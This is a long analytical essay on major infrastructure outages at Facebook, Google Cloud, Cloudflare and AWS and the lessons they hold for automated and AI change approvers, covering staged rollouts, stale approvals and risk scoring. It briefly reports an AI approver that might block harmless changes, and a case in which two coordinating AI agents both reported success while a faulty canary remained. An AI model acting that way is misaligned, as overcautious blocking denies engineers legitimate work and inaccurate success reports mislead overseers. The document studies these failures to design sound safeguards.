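A checker can make people careless and still be worth having. Suppose engineers without one would issue one disastrous command a year, and a checker stops 90% of such commands. If the engineers stay as careful as before, one gets through every ten years. If they relax and issue five a year, one gets through every two years, which is still better than having no checker. The checker does more harm than good only if disastrous commands become more than ten times as common. But if a bug disables it completely, all five get through each year, and the company is worse off than if it had never had one.

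How long this lasts depends on how soon somebody notices the bug. A broken checker looks the same as a working one until a harmful command arrives. Meta's monitoring engineers faced a similar problem with alerts that silently failed to fire, and built a system called MonMon to find them. It feeds artificial data into the monitoring tools and verifies that the right alert reaches an engineer. A company could test an approver in a similar way, by regularly submitting harmful changes that cannot take effect and checking whether the approver stops them. Facebook has not said whether it tested the audit tool like this before the outage.

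### A checker with nothing behind it

There is much better evidence that the audit tool was a single point of failure, a part whose failure alone can bring down the whole system. By Facebook's own account, a single command got past the faulty tool and took down the entire backbone. If there were other safeguards, they also failed to prevent the outage.

Fred Cohen, who runs a security consultancy, told Geer that no single act should have such consequences and that all tools have bugs. He also called Facebook negligent, which is harder to judge while the command and the bug remain secret. If the tool failed to detect the danger, better analysis would help. If it detected the danger but failed to block the command, the remedy would be to require explicit approval from the checker before any command runs, so that a crash in the checker stops the command.

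Making the checker more accurate would help only up to a point. Geer cites an estimate that the outage cost Facebook about $60 million. If a delay still costs $100, a command that could do this much damage should be approved only if the chance that it will is below about 1 in 600,000. It would be very hard to show that any approver, human or AI, can judge risks that finely. Even that precision would not be enough for a large network, because changes are so frequent. *Backbone Change Management* (Subraveti, 2025) describes a backbone that undergoes more than a million operations a year, with human involvement in less than 0.5% of them. If every operation carried a risk right at the limit, the operator would still have one or two such outages a year on average.

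It is more practical to make sure that a wrong approval can't take down everything. The system Subraveti describes has one check that simulates whether the remaining capacity would exceed demand, and another that limits how many operations can take place within a group of devices, whatever the simulation predicts. The limit would still apply if the simulation had a bug, as long as the two checks didn't share the faulty code.

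A staged rollout provides another barrier. Each plane in Meta's backbone is meant to contain its own failures and updates. If Facebook had run the command on one plane first and checked the result, the other seven might have kept working. It is unknown whether the command could have been run that way. Engineers may have seen no reason to stage a command that was only supposed to measure something. An AI approver could easily make the same mistake if it classified the risk of changes by their stated purpose. It would need to consider what a command could do, including when it goes wrong.

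Meta has since added barriers of this kind. *Safe Change Management in Meta Data Centers* (Meta, 2024) describes staged rollouts that stop automatically if too many of the network devices in a phase become unhealthy. A separate system, which Meta calls a "second line of defense", monitors whole regions and data centres and pauses the rollout if a bad change gets past the checks on individual devices. Meta also acknowledged that some network changes were still being made by routes that might lack sufficient protection, and it started a programme to bring them under control.

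A later incident at Meta shows how much a staged rollout can help when the normal repair method has failed. *(Almost) Fail & Tell* (Lopreiato, Iyengar and colleagues, 2026) describes a faulty update to a scheduler, the software that starts and stops programs across a data centre. The scheduler wrongly shut down programs that were running, including one that stored its own records, and then broke down itself. Engineers could not reverse the update in the usual way because that required a working scheduler. Meta had tools to find such circular dependencies, but this one went undetected.

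The update had reached only one data centre, however. Engineers moved its users elsewhere, so most people noticed only a short interruption. The engineers then restarted the scheduler with an emergency tool that did not depend on it. Meta had built and tested the tool beforehand, but engineers rarely needed it, so the company has since made regular practice with it compulsory.

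## Google Cloud and Cloudflare in 2025, where data changes skipped staged rollout

Meta's faulty scheduler did little damage because the update had reached only one data centre. Google and Cloudflare also release new software in stages, but in 2025 staged release did not contain three large outages at the two companies. Each time, the failure spread through data or a setting that the companies distributed separately from their software, and that reached servers around the world within seconds.

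### Google Cloud, 12 June

Google Cloud rents out computing power, storage and other services, which customers' programs use by sending requests. A program called Service Control checks whether each request is authorised and within the customer's usage limit, or quota. Every region runs its own copy, which reads quota policies from a database in that region. Ventrata's *Google Cloud APIs Degradation* (2025), a status page from one of Google's customers, reprints Google's report on what went wrong.

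On 29 May Google added new quota checks to Service Control and released the code region by region. The faulty code ran only after a certain kind of policy change, and none occurred during the rollout, so no region showed a problem. The new checks had an off switch, which Google calls a "red button". But the engineers had not written code to handle errors and had not put the checks behind a feature flag, a setting that turns a new feature on for a few users or regions at a time.

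At about 10:45 a.m. Pacific time on 12 June, a new policy with some fields unintentionally left blank entered the databases. Google manages quotas globally, so it copies quota data to all regions almost instantly. In every region, Service Control read the blank fields, tried to use a value that wasn't there, and crashed, then restarted and crashed again.

Google's engineers were working on the problem within 2 minutes and had found the cause within 10. The bad policy had spread in seconds, but the red button, an off switch that Google had built for this situation, was ready only after about 25 minutes and had taken effect everywhere within 40. Congdon (2025), in *When Red Buttons Arent Enough*, suggests that the team may have expected the switch to work faster, and concludes that an off switch can't replace trying out new code gradually.

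Smaller regions recovered first. In us-central1, one of the larger regions, so many copies of Service Control restarted together that they overloaded the database they all had to read. Programs can avoid this by waiting a random time before they try again, and longer after each failure, but Service Control did not. For example, if 10,000 copies restart in the same second and each reads the database once, a random wait of up to 100 seconds cuts the load from 10,000 requests a second to about 100.

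Engineers limited how quickly new copies could start and sent some of the traffic to other databases. Service Control took up to 2 hours and 40 minutes to recover fully in us-central1, and some products that depended on it took longer. Google (2025) reported on its status page that the whole outage lasted three hours. Google's first public notice came about an hour after the crashes began, because the outage had also taken down the system it uses to post them.

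Google said a feature flag would have exposed the fault before the code reached production. *Quick takes on the GCP public incident write-up* (Lorin Hochstein, Surfing Complexity, 2025) questions this, because the fault stayed hidden in production for two weeks. A flag would have helped if the checks had still been off in most regions when the blank policy arrived, but a cautious team could easily have turned them on everywhere within those two weeks and seen nothing wrong.

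Releasing the policy in stages would have been a more reliable safeguard, because the first region to receive it would have crashed at once, before the policy reached the others. Google has promised to roll out such data gradually in future, which Congdon considers the most important of its remedies. Hochstein points out that quota data would then differ between regions for a while, which could cause new kinds of failure.

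It is unclear whether anyone approved the policy. TrustLayer's *Google Cloud Major Outage* (2025) reprints an early statement in which Google blamed an "invalid automated quota update". Google didn't say in its full report whether the policy change was automated, but it did mention freezing "manual policy pushes" afterwards. If a program generated the policy and sent it out, the data that crashed the May code may have gone through no release process, although the code itself had gone through a careful one.

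### Cloudflare, 18 November

Cloudflare's main product is a proxy, software that sits between a customer's website and its visitors. It stores copies of pages and blocks malicious requests, as The Pragmatic Engineer's *The Pulse* explains. One part of the proxy, Bot Management, uses a machine-learning model to estimate whether each request comes from a person or a program. The model relies on a list of traits, called features. Bot operators change tactics quickly, so Cloudflare generates a new file of these features every five minutes and sends it to its whole network.

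Prince (2025), in *Cloudflare outage on November 18, 2025*, traced the outage to a permissions change in the database that produces this file. The database's users could already reach a set of underlying tables indirectly. At 11:05 UTC engineers began making that access explicit, so that the database could apply limits to each user and stop one person's bad query from affecting others. As a side effect, a request to list a table's columns now also returned those of the underlying tables.

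The program that built the feature file made exactly this request, and it gave the name of the table but not of the database. It now got many columns twice, and the file doubled in size. The proxy had reserved memory for at most 200 features, far more than the 60 or so in use. The new file exceeded the limit, and the newer version of the proxy crashed. (Twice 60 is only 120, so a simple doubling doesn't explain this. Prince wrote that the number of rows had "more than" doubled and gave no count.)

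Customers on the older version of the proxy saw no errors, but Bot Management gave every request a score of zero. Any customer who had set the proxy to block bots would have turned away many real visitors.

The failures were intermittent at first because engineers were applying the permission change to the database's machines gradually. Every five minutes the query ran on one of those machines. If the machine had the new permissions, Cloudflare sent out a bad file and the network failed. Otherwise it sent out a good file and the network recovered. Once all the machines had the new permissions, every file was bad and the network stayed down.

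A fault inside a company's own software rarely comes and goes like this, so the engineers first suspected an attack. Cloudflare had recently faced several huge floods of malicious traffic. By coincidence, its status page also failed, although another company hosts it and it doesn't depend on Cloudflare. This led some of the team to think somebody was attacking both.

An automatic test detected the problem at 11:31, three minutes after visitors to customers' sites began seeing errors. For the next hour and a half, engineers focused on Workers KV, a Cloudflare storage service that was failing because of the proxy. By 13:37 they were confident that the feature file had caused the outage. They stopped producing new files at 14:24, and by 14:30 they had sent out an old one that worked. The remaining services were back to normal by 17:06.

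Cloudflare had staged the permission change, but this didn't help because each updated machine could produce a file for the entire network. The staging also made the cause harder to find. Nobody examined the file before it went out, and nobody could have kept up with twelve new files an hour. An approver who saw only the changes that people submitted would never have seen the file.

Prince's first list of remedies included stricter checks on Cloudflare's own configuration files and more network-wide switches for turning features off. The next day, jmason.ie's *Cloudflare outage on November 18, 2025* (2025) quoted an observer who noticed that the list didn't include releasing configuration in stages.

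### Cloudflare, 5 December

By early December, Cloudflare had begun planning staged rollouts for configuration changes, but it hadn't finished this work when another setting caused an outage. That week, researchers had disclosed a serious security flaw in React, a popular tool for building websites. Cloudflare's proxy holds part of each request in memory to check it for attacks. To protect more customers from the flaw, engineers were raising the amount it holds from 128 kilobytes to 1 megabyte. They released this change gradually and noticed during the release that an internal testing tool didn't support the larger size.

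Nobody needed the tool at the time, and it had no effect on customers' traffic, so the engineers decided to turn it off. They made this seemingly harmless change through the global configuration system, which has no stages and reaches every server within seconds. They had used a slower rollout for the change that looked risky.

The tool worked through a rule with the action "execute", which makes the proxy run a second set of rules. Engineers disabled that rule with a "killswitch", which is meant to turn off a misbehaving rule quickly. They followed the standard procedure, and Cloudflare had used the killswitch several times before, but never on an "execute" rule (Cloudflare, 2025). The proxy correctly skipped the second set of rules, but then tried to read their results, which did not exist, and returned an error instead of the web page.

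This bug had been in the old version of the proxy for many years, and the new version, written in a different programming language, did not have it. The outage therefore affected only customers who were still on the old version and who also used a standard set of Cloudflare's security rules. They accounted for about 28% of the web traffic Cloudflare handled. (Its later resilience plan says 28% of applications, which is a different measure.)

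The setting went out at 08:47 UTC and reached the whole network a minute later. Alarms fired at 08:50, engineers reversed the setting at 09:11, and service was back by 09:12, after about 25 minutes of disruption. The reversal took only a minute to spread because it used the same fast route as the original change.

Hochstein, in Surfing Complexity's *Quick takes on the Dec 5 Cloudflare outage* (2025), presumes that people at Cloudflare saw the change as routine, but notes that the company didn't say how risky they had judged it. He also warns against concluding from two outages in three weeks that Cloudflare was becoming less reliable. If twelve unrelated outages fall at random over a year, the chance that every month gets exactly one is about 1 in 19,000, so some will almost certainly bunch together. That warning is fair, but these two outages weren't entirely unrelated, because both spread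 through the same route, which Cloudflare knew was dangerous after the first.

### What an approver would have needed to see

None of these changes looked dangerous on its own. Each did harm only in combination with a latent defect in code already in production.

| Outage | The change as written | What it met in production | A test that would probably have exposed it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Google, 12 June | A quota policy with some blank fields | New code that had never run and crashed on blank fields | Loading the policy in one region first |
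| Cloudflare, 18 November | Explicit permission to see tables that users could already reach | A query that didn't name a database, and a limit of 200 features | Generating the file with the new permissions and loading it on one server |
| Cloudflare, 5 December | An internal testing tool turned off | Old code that failed when the proxy skipped an "execute" rule | Turning the tool off on one server with the old proxy |

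Of the three changes, the Google policy was the easiest to recognise as faulty, since a careful reader could have noticed the blank fields. An automatic rule requiring a value in every field would have rejected it without any judgement. But blank fields are often harmless, and to know that these were dangerous, an approver would have needed to see the code from 29 May and know that it had never run. People at Google had that information, since somebody had thought the new checks risky enough to build an off switch for them, and the engineers on duty found the cause within 10 minutes. But whoever released the policy, if a person did, may not have had it.

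To foresee the November failure, an approver would have had to trace the effect of the permission change through the query and the file to a memory limit in the proxy. It seems unlikely that a person approving the change had all this in mind. Even with the network already failing, Cloudflare's engineers needed two hours to connect the failures to the file.

An AI could, in principle, do better here. It could search all of Cloudflare's code for queries that list columns without naming a database, which few people would have the patience to do. It would still have to recognise that one of those queries mattered much more than the others. If it refused every permission change whose effects it couldn't fully trace, it would block many harmless ones.

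The problem with the December change would have taken less searching to find. An approver would have had to check whether anyone had ever used the killswitch on this type of rule, and then either read the code that handled the result or try the change on one server. Cloudflare presumably had the records to show whether anyone had. But the engineers had a written procedure that had worked before, and nothing in Cloudflare's account suggests that the procedure told them to check. An AI approver that relied on the same procedure and its past success would probably have approved the change too.

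All three faults appeared as soon as the bad data or setting reached a server it could break. If each change had first run for a few minutes on a small part of the network, an ordinary error alarm would probably have caught the fault, even if nobody understood the cause. For changes like these, releasing gradually is more useful than having a better reviewer.

### Cloudflare's "Fail Small" programme

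Two weeks after the December outage, Cloudflare's *Code Orange* (2025) set out a programme called "Code Orange: Fail Small", which took priority over all other work. Its central aim was to treat configuration like software. New software already went through a staged rollout with automatic rollback, starting with employees' traffic and then that of non-paying customers. Configuration changes had bypassed these safeguards and could reach 90% of Cloudflare's servers within seconds.

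In spring 2026 Cloudflare announced that the programme was complete. A new system called Snapstone packages configuration changes and puts them through the same process as software. It can handle data files like the one in November and settings like the one in December. If a server can't read a new file, it now keeps using the last good one. If there isn't one, the service may let traffic through with reduced protection if blocking it would be worse for customers.

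Cloudflare also revised its emergency procedures. It protects its internal systems with its own security products, so a network-wide outage could lock engineers out of the tools they needed to fix it, and this slowed them down in both outages. Before the changes, only a handful of people had emergency ("break-glass") access, and it covered few tools. The company built backup access to 18 key services and held a drill with more than 200 people in April 2026.

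Cloudflare's safety work itself caused an outage in February 2026. Some customers use their own internet addresses with Cloudflare, and staff had removed these by hand on request. As part of Code Orange, engineers wrote a program to automate the removals. According to Tuber and Trumic (2026), in *Cloudflare outage on February 20, 2026*, the program was meant to request only the blocks of addresses awaiting deletion, but it left the setting for selecting them empty. The server handled this as a request for all blocks, and the program started deleting them.

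The faulty program had passed code review and testing, which focused on the steps a customer would take. It removed about 1,100 blocks, a quarter of the total, in the 50 minutes before an engineer stopped it. Most customers were unaffected because the program worked through the list gradually. At the same pace, removing all the blocks would have taken more than three hours. Restoring the blocks took much longer than removing them, and the incident lasted 6 hours and 7 minutes.

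Cloudflare says the finished programme would have prevented the November and December outages, which is plausible because it designed the remedies around those outages. It is harder to say how well the remedies will work on a different fault. Cloudflare wrote that it releases configuration in stages "in most cases", and that teams bring a type of configuration into Snapstone once they have identified it as dangerous, but nobody had identified the December change as dangerous.

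Operators will also have to keep a fast route for urgent changes. On both days engineers ended the outage by sending a correction to the whole network at once, and Cloudflare's customers sometimes need protection from a new attack within minutes. A person or AI that can declare a change urgent can let it skip the stages, and that decision needs at least as much care as approving the change itself.

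### Whether AI review is among the remedies

Cloudflare collected its engineering standards in a rulebook called the Codex, and an AI reviewer checks new code against it. One rule bans, except in tests, the programming shortcut that made the proxy crash in November instead of handling the error. Another requires services to check that the systems they depend on are in an expected state. Cloudflare argues that these rules would have led reviewers to reject the code behind both outages before release.

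Cloudflare's *Orchestrating AI Code Review at scale* (2026) describes how the reviewer works. Up to seven specialised AI agents read a pull request, each checking for one kind of problem, such as security or performance. Another model collects their findings, discards weak ones and decides whether to approve or block the change. It is biased towards approval, so a single warning doesn't block an otherwise clean change. Cloudflare says the system doesn't replace human review.

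Over 30 days starting in March 2026, the AI reviewer reviewed 48,095 pull requests, and engineers overrode it on 288 of them, or 0.6%. That low rate, which Cloudflare is proud of, mainly shows that the reviewer rarely blocks changes engineers want to make. A reviewer that approved everything would never need an override. Cloudflare hasn't published how many harmful changes the reviewer stopped or let through.

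Reimann's *How Cloudflare enforces engineering standards using AI* gives later numbers for the Codex alone. Over about four months, the reviewer found close to 230,000 violations and withheld approval for almost 16,000 of them (7%), giving only advice on the rest. New rules are advisory at first, and the reviewer can block changes over them only after people decide to enforce them. Reimann also reports that Cloudflare is moving some rules into linters, simple programs that check code for fixed patterns within milliseconds. A linter could probably enforce the ban on the November shortcut without AI.

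A model can probably help most by reading code for unhandled errors. Google's crash in June and Cloudflare's failures in December and February all came from code that mishandled a missing value, which a reviewer can often see in the code itself. But the reviewer mostly reads new changes, so it can miss old bugs like the December one, which had been in the code for many years. Its security agent has instructions to ignore problems in old code that a change doesn't affect.

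The reviewer is weaker on the changes that set off the outages. According to Cloudflare, it can notice when a change alters what one system provides to others, but it can't verify that all those systems have adapted. The permission change in November failed because a dependent system hadn't adapted. Changes of ten lines or fewer normally get the lightest review, with only two agents and a cheaper coordinating model, unless they touch files that look security-related. Changing a permission or a switch often takes only a few lines. In December, the size of the diff would have been as poor a guide to risk as the engineers' belief that the tool didn't matter.

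An AI reviewer can also fail along with the network it protects. Cloudflare's reviewer uses models from OpenAI and Anthropic, and Congdon lists both companies among those affected by Google's June outage. If a provider fails, Cloudflare can redirect reviews to other models within seconds, but it stores the setting for this in Workers KV, one of the services that failed in November. Engineers can still force approval of a repair by writing "break glass" on the pull request. The system checks for those words before the review starts, so the override doesn't require a working model.

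## The Amazon Web Services outage of October 2025, when automation relied on an outdated check

On the night of 19 October 2025, a program at Amazon Web Services (AWS) made the right check before applying a change, but it then fell so far behind that the result was out of date when the change took effect. DynamoDB, a database that many other AWS services rely on, lost its network address in Northern Virginia, the company's most popular region, and the disruption lasted about 14 and a half hours. In the Google and Cloudflare outages, by contrast, nobody compared the change with the code it would meet in production.

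### A Planner and three Enactors

DynamoDB has hundreds of load balancers in each region, which spread customers' requests over its servers. A customer's program looks up DynamoDB's name in DNS and gets the address of one load balancer. AWS adds capacity and moves traffic all the time, so software keeps the DNS records up to date. According to AWS's *Summary of the Amazon DynamoDB Service Disruption*, this software has two parts. The Planner monitors the load balancers and writes plans that list which ones to use and what share of traffic each should get. The Enactor applies the plans in Route 53, AWS's DNS service.

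AWS runs three independent Enactors that do the same work in separate groups of data centres, so that updates continue if one fails. Craig Howard, a DynamoDB engineer, explained how they coordinate in a talk transcribed automatically in Kazuya's *AWS re:Invent 2025*. An Enactor must hold a lock before it updates an endpoint, a name that customers connect to. Other AWS teams keep such locks in DynamoDB, but the DynamoDB team put its locks in Route 53 so that it wouldn't need DynamoDB to repair DynamoDB. Each endpoint has its own lock, so an Enactor working through the list of endpoints may have to wait several times.

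Before an Enactor started on a plan, it checked that the plan was newer than the last one applied, and it did not check again after that. This check worked as an approval, because a plan that passed went to every endpoint on the list.

### How an old plan replaced a new one

The plan numbers below are invented.

1. Plan 109 is in use. Enactor A picks up plan 110, confirms that it is newer and starts on the endpoints.
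2. A finds that another Enactor holds the lock it needs, so it waits and tries again. The Enactors usually lose out about equally often, but this time A fails several times in a row and falls far behind.
3. The Planner keeps writing plans and reaches 145. Enactor B picks up plan 145, confirms that it is newer and quickly applies it to all the endpoints.
4. B starts a clean-up job, which deletes plans much older than the one it has just applied.
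5. A finally gets the lock for DynamoDB's main endpoint and applies plan 110 over plan 145. It does not repeat its check.
6. B's clean-up deletes plan 110 because it is 35 plans old. The main endpoint was using that plan, so its address record is now empty.
7. An Enactor tries to install plan 146. In the same step it must save the current plan as the one to return to if 146 turns out to be bad. The current plan no longer exists, so the whole step fails, and it fails for every Enactor that tries.

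The engineers had expected an Enactor to occasionally restore a slightly older plan, which did no harm because a newer one soon replaced it. They hadn't anticipated a plan so old that the clean-up would delete it. Even then, Howard said, the system would have recovered quickly if it could have applied the next plan. Surfing Complexity's *aws reinvent talk on their oct 25 incident* (2025) lists five mechanisms that AWS had added for reliability and that together caused the failure: the spare Enactors, the locks, the clean-up, the all-or-nothing updates and the rollback record.

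The clean-up also relied on the assumption that an old plan is not in use. The address record would have survived if the clean-up had checked whether any endpoint still used plan 110 and kept the plan if one did. The check and the deletion would have needed to happen in a single step, or A could have switched to the plan in between.

This fault would have been hard to catch in review. After the outage, AWS built a formal model, a mathematical description of all the states the system can be in, and found that the original design was correct. The fault came from small details in later changes to the code. Whoever approved those changes could not have relied on tests to find it either. Howard said a test might run a million times without producing this sequence of events.

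### Recovery in stages

The empty record set off a series of failures, some of which began only after DynamoDB was working again.

| Failure | Pacific time, 19–20 October | How engineers ended it |
|---|---|---|
| Programs could not connect to DynamoDB | 11:48 p.m. to 2:40 a.m. | Restored the DNS records by hand |
| The server manager collapsed under its backlog | 2:25 to 5:28 a.m. | Limited new work and restarted the manager's machines |
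| New servers waited too long for network settings | 6:21 to 10:36 a.m. | Reduced the load on the system that sends the settings |
| Load balancers lost working capacity | 5:30 a.m. to 2:09 p.m. | Turned off automatic removal at 9:36 a.m. |

Engineers had identified DynamoDB's DNS records as the problem by 12:38 a.m. The responsible team had received hundreds of alarms, and took 15 minutes to find the one that pointed directly at the cause. Many of the team's repair tools then turned out to need a working Enactor. The records also had long machine-generated names, which tired people found hard to tell apart. The DNS data was complete again by 2:25 a.m., and customers could connect as their stored copies of the empty answer expired over the next 15 minutes.

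The second failure was in EC2, which rents out virtual servers. The software that manages EC2's physical machines must check in with each one every few minutes to renew a lease, and it needs DynamoDB to do so. During the outage, the leases gradually ran out. Existing virtual servers kept running, but a physical machine without a lease could not host new ones.

When DynamoDB came back, the manager tried to renew the leases across the whole fleet. There were so many that attempts timed out before they finished, and the manager then added new attempts to the queue. If it could process 100 leases a minute and each attempt expired after five minutes, for example, any attempt with more than 500 ahead of it would expire before its turn, and the retries would keep the queue full. AWS had no established procedure for recovering from this. Engineers tried several remedies before they limited incoming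 work at 4:14 a.m. and began restarting selected machines, which emptied their queues. All the leases were back by 5:28 a.m.

By then a backlog of network settings had built up, so new virtual servers started without the connections they needed. This made the health checks that AWS's Network Load Balancer uses to decide which machines should receive traffic unreliable. Working machines failed the checks, then passed, then failed again, and the software kept removing them from DNS and putting them back. The extra work slowed the checking system, which triggered automatic removal of capacity in whole groups of data centres. Some customers' remaining machines could not carry the load. AWS turned off the automatic removal at 9:36 a.m., which brought the working machines back, and turned it on again at 2:09 p.m., which it counts as the end of this stage.

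EC2 returned to normal at 1:50 p.m., after engineers gradually lifted the limits on new requests. A few services took longer, and AWS did not finish repairing its Redshift databases until 4:05 a.m. the next day.

### Limits on how fast automation may act

Every region used the same DNS software, so the same failure could have happened in any of them. By 5:38 a.m. AWS had disabled the Planner and the Enactors worldwide. This froze the DNS records, but DynamoDB could keep running because AWS adds its capacity well before it is needed. Engineers had a tested fix by 22 October, released it to a first region on 24 October and had the automation running again everywhere by 28 October.

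AWS also announced "velocity control", a limit on how much capacity one load balancer can remove when health checks fail, but gave no figure for it. Suppose a service has 90 machines and needs 40 to carry its traffic. If faulty checks report 60 healthy machines as failed, automation without a limit will remove them all, leaving 30, and the service will fail. With a limit of 30 removals, 60 machines remain and customers notice nothing, even though every removal was a mistake.

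The limit does some harm when the checks are right. If 45 of the machines really are broken, the limit keeps 15 of them among the 60 in service, where they receive a quarter of requests. Without the limit, the 45 good machines could have carried all the traffic. Such a limit is worth having where losing most of the capacity would be much worse than leaving some bad machines in place for a while, which is true of most large services. A person can then look at the remaining machines and decide whether to remove more.

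To address backlogs like the one in EC2, AWS promised to limit incoming work based on the length of the queue. The DynamoDB team also noticed that most of its DNS plans came from added capacity or routine traffic shifts, which could have been carried out over hours. Howard said that the fault would never have come to light with fewer plans. He suggested a slow lane for everyday changes and a fast lane for emergencies, such as moving traffic out of a failing data centre. But a rarely used fast lane may not work when needed, so he left open whether to separate the two.

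Speed limits don't help if a single action can do all the damage, as the deletion of plan 110 did. AWS is therefore dividing DynamoDB into isolated units called cells, each with its own DNS management. It had already divided other parts of the service this way, but not DNS management.

### An approval is valid only for the state in which it was given

A's check was correct when A made it, because plan 110 was newer than plan 109, but it stopped being correct when B applied plan 145. Security researchers call this a time-of-check to time-of-use fault. *Stateful Governance for Concurrent Agentic Systems* (Peng, 2026) calls it a "stale authorization", or a "stale approval" when a person gave the permission.

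Two approvers working at once can cause the same fault without a long delay. Suppose a service has ten servers and needs nine, and two AI agents each try to take one out for maintenance. If both check before either server is removed, each sees ten running and approves its own change, which leaves eight. Peng tested the same problem with money, using 256 scripted requests against a budget with room for 50. Two systems that checked the budget before each payment but didn't tie the check to the payment let through about 80, while the systems that tied them together let through exactly 50.

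AI approvers are more likely than simple programs to rely on an outdated check because they take longer to decide. Yang, Li and colleagues (2026) point out in *Position: Multi-Agent Systems Should Prioritize Concurrency Control* that a model may reason for seconds or minutes about an action that takes milliseconds. If the relevant state changes once an hour on average, the chance that it changes during the decision is 1 in 360,000 for a rule that takes 10 milliseconds and about 8% for a model that takes five minutes.

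*CoAgent* (Lyu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) records a case on a live cluster of servers. Agent A had to find and repair every service running a faulty version of its software. Agent B had to set up a canary, a copy of one service that would later receive a little real traffic. A listed the services before the copy existed. B read the version number at 4.5 seconds, while it was still the faulty one, and used it to create the copy at 6.1 seconds. A then repaired the three services on its list. Both agents reported success, but the faulty copy remained in place for the next release. On ten pairs of tasks designed to conflict, agents without coordination reached a correct result in only 13% of trials.

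A more capable model might not have avoided this, since each agent's steps were reasonable on their own. *Tracking State Footprints* (Mraz, Şerban and colleagues, 2026) makes the same argument about coding agents that overwrite one another's work. It concludes that a deterministic component, which follows fixed rules whatever the model does, should enforce the order of changes. Databases have used such rules, known as concurrency control, for decades.

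### Rechecking when the change takes effect

The standard remedy is to approve a change only for a particular state of the system and reject it if that state has since changed. Terraform, a tool that sets up infrastructure from written descriptions, does this with plans that people save and apply later. *Question on "Error: Saved plan is stale"*, a thread on its maker's forum, explains that every record of the infrastructure's state has a serial number. Terraform stores this number in the plan and rejects the plan if the latest record has a different one.

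GitHub's *About protected branches* describes an optional setting that works similarly for code. GitHub saves the diff the reviewer approved and cancels the approval if the diff changes, even if another merged pull request caused the change. The setting doesn't account for changes in production conditions. If an agent approved a shorter database timeout on Monday and the database slowed down on Tuesday, the approval would still be valid because the code hadn't changed.

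The check and the write also have to happen as one indivisible step. Pang, Chen and colleagues (2026) describe in *Loop Engineering* how coding agents at a small design company need a person's approval for one exact version of the code. In one case a new edit cancelled the approval, as intended. But Pang and colleagues acknowledge that the code could still change between the agents' last check and their write. Lilienthal and Hong (2025) combined pairs of agent actions into single tools in *Mind the Gap*, which cut the average gap between the actions from 1.77 seconds to 0.08. A change during the gap is then much less likely, but still possible.

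The Enactors already used an indivisible check for their lock. Each update to Route 53 first confirmed that the Enactor still held the lock, and Route 53 rejected the entire update if it didn't. A similar condition on the plan number would probably have stopped plan 110. AWS has not published the details of its fix.

An approval should also work only once. *Beyond Approved Actions* (2026) proposes a system that marks an approval as used just before the action starts. If the agent crashes and tries again, it can't repeat the action under the same approval.

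It is harder to decide how much of the state an approval should depend on. In the case Lyu and colleagues recorded, B could have rechecked the version number just before creating the copy and found it unchanged. The outdated information was A's list of services. A looked again at the end and saw the new copy, but judged it outside the task. So a recheck has to cover everything the decision relied on, and a mismatch has to block the change or force a new decision.

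If an approval depends on too many things staying the same, however, almost no operations can go ahead. The backbone that Subraveti described has over a million operations a year, or about two a minute. If a model took five minutes to approve an operation, about ten others would happen in the meantime, so an approval that required the whole network to stay the same would nearly always be void.

Locking the state during the decision avoids this but makes others wait. In Peng's tests, a lock on everything stopped all unrelated work while one request awaited approval. Rechecking let the other work continue, but a competing request then used up the budget and the approval was lost. Reserving only what the pending request needed preserved the approval and let unrelated work continue. For the ten servers, that would mean counting a server as gone from the moment an agent asks to remove it. This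 works well for capacity and quotas, which are easy to count, but not for something like the list of services that A relied on.

Lyu and colleagues tried a method that depends on the model's judgement. Their software notifies an agent when something it has read changes, and the agent decides whether its work needs repair. This was 1.4 times as fast as running the agents one after the other, while locks gave almost no speedup because the agents kept blocking each other. But in 5% of trials an agent wrongly dismissed a change that mattered. That may be acceptable for work people can easily undo, but for a deletion like that of plan 110, a fixed rule that blocks the write is safer.

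### What carries over to AI approvers

According to AWS's account, the outage involved ordinary automation, unlike Amazon's incidents with AI tools. No AI model wrote, approved or applied the DNS plans. Engineers later used Amazon Q, the company's AI assistant, to search the logs. The first failure it identified had occurred more than half a minute after the trouble began, so it was an effect rather than the cause, but it still helped them narrow the search. Amazon Q also helped them compare the code with the formal model. It found the differences that had led to the fault, along with some that were only simplifications in the model.

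An AI approver needs to recheck at least as much as an Enactor does. Using three copies that work the same way is also at least as much of a weakness for AI approvers. The spare Enactors protected DynamoDB against a broken machine, but none of them could install a plan once the current plan was missing. Three copies of one model might likewise all refuse, or all allow, the same repair.

An AI might have done better than the Enactors. If it had noticed that it was 35 plans behind, it could have stopped and asked for help, even without a rule for that situation. It might also have found a way around the missing rollback record, a task that took people more than two hours. But an agent that can improvise repairs to DNS records could also make harmful changes to them, so it would need the same limits on what it may remove.

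The formal model is the remedy least likely to work for an AI approver. AWS could examine every sequence of steps because the Enactors follow fixed rules, but nobody can list everything a language model might decide. Engineers can still model the software around the AI and prove, for example, that no outdated plan can take effect, whichever plans the AI approves.

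## Models that predict or detect harmful changes, at Meta, Prime Video and Microsoft

A proof about the software around an approver can rule out an outdated plan, but it doesn't show whether a new change is safe. Before release, companies can estimate the risk from the change itself, based on past changes that caused outages. They can also release the change to a few machines and watch for trouble. Prediction can stop a change before it affects anyone, but most of its warnings are false. Detection relies on real symptoms, so the change has to harm some machines or users first.

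### How a risk score replaced Meta's code freezes

Meta used to stop engineers from adding code around holidays and big events, when an outage would do the most damage and few people were available to fix it. Engineers objected that these code freezes also blocked harmless work, such as changes to internal tools (Mockus, Abreu and colleagues, 2025, *Leveraging Risk Models to Improve Productivity for Effective Code Un-Freeze at Scale*). Meta then asked an expert in each area to list the riskiest parts of the code and restricted changes only there. On past data, these lists would have held back 27% of all changes but only 38% of those that caused outages.

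A statistical model did better and would have caught 61% of the harmful changes while holding back the same 27%. Its strongest signals were whether a change touched a file involved in an earlier outage, whether it touched core code, and how many lines it altered. The model also rated changes with more reviewers as riskier, probably because engineers ask for extra reviewers when they suspect trouble. Mockus and colleagues would not deploy a version whose ratings seemed to imply that people should use fewer reviewers. An AI approver trained on the same kind of records could also mistake extra reviewers for a cause of risk.

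In the winter freeze of 2023, the model held back 16% of changes, about a third of which went ahead after their authors gave a reason. Engineers landed 42% more changes than in the previous winter's freeze, and outages fell by 52%, so outages per change fell by about two-thirds. Something besides the model probably helped, such as engineers taking more care. Even if the model had caught 61% of harmful changes by holding back only 16% of all changes, and nothing had screened changes the year before, outages per change would have fallen by only about half.

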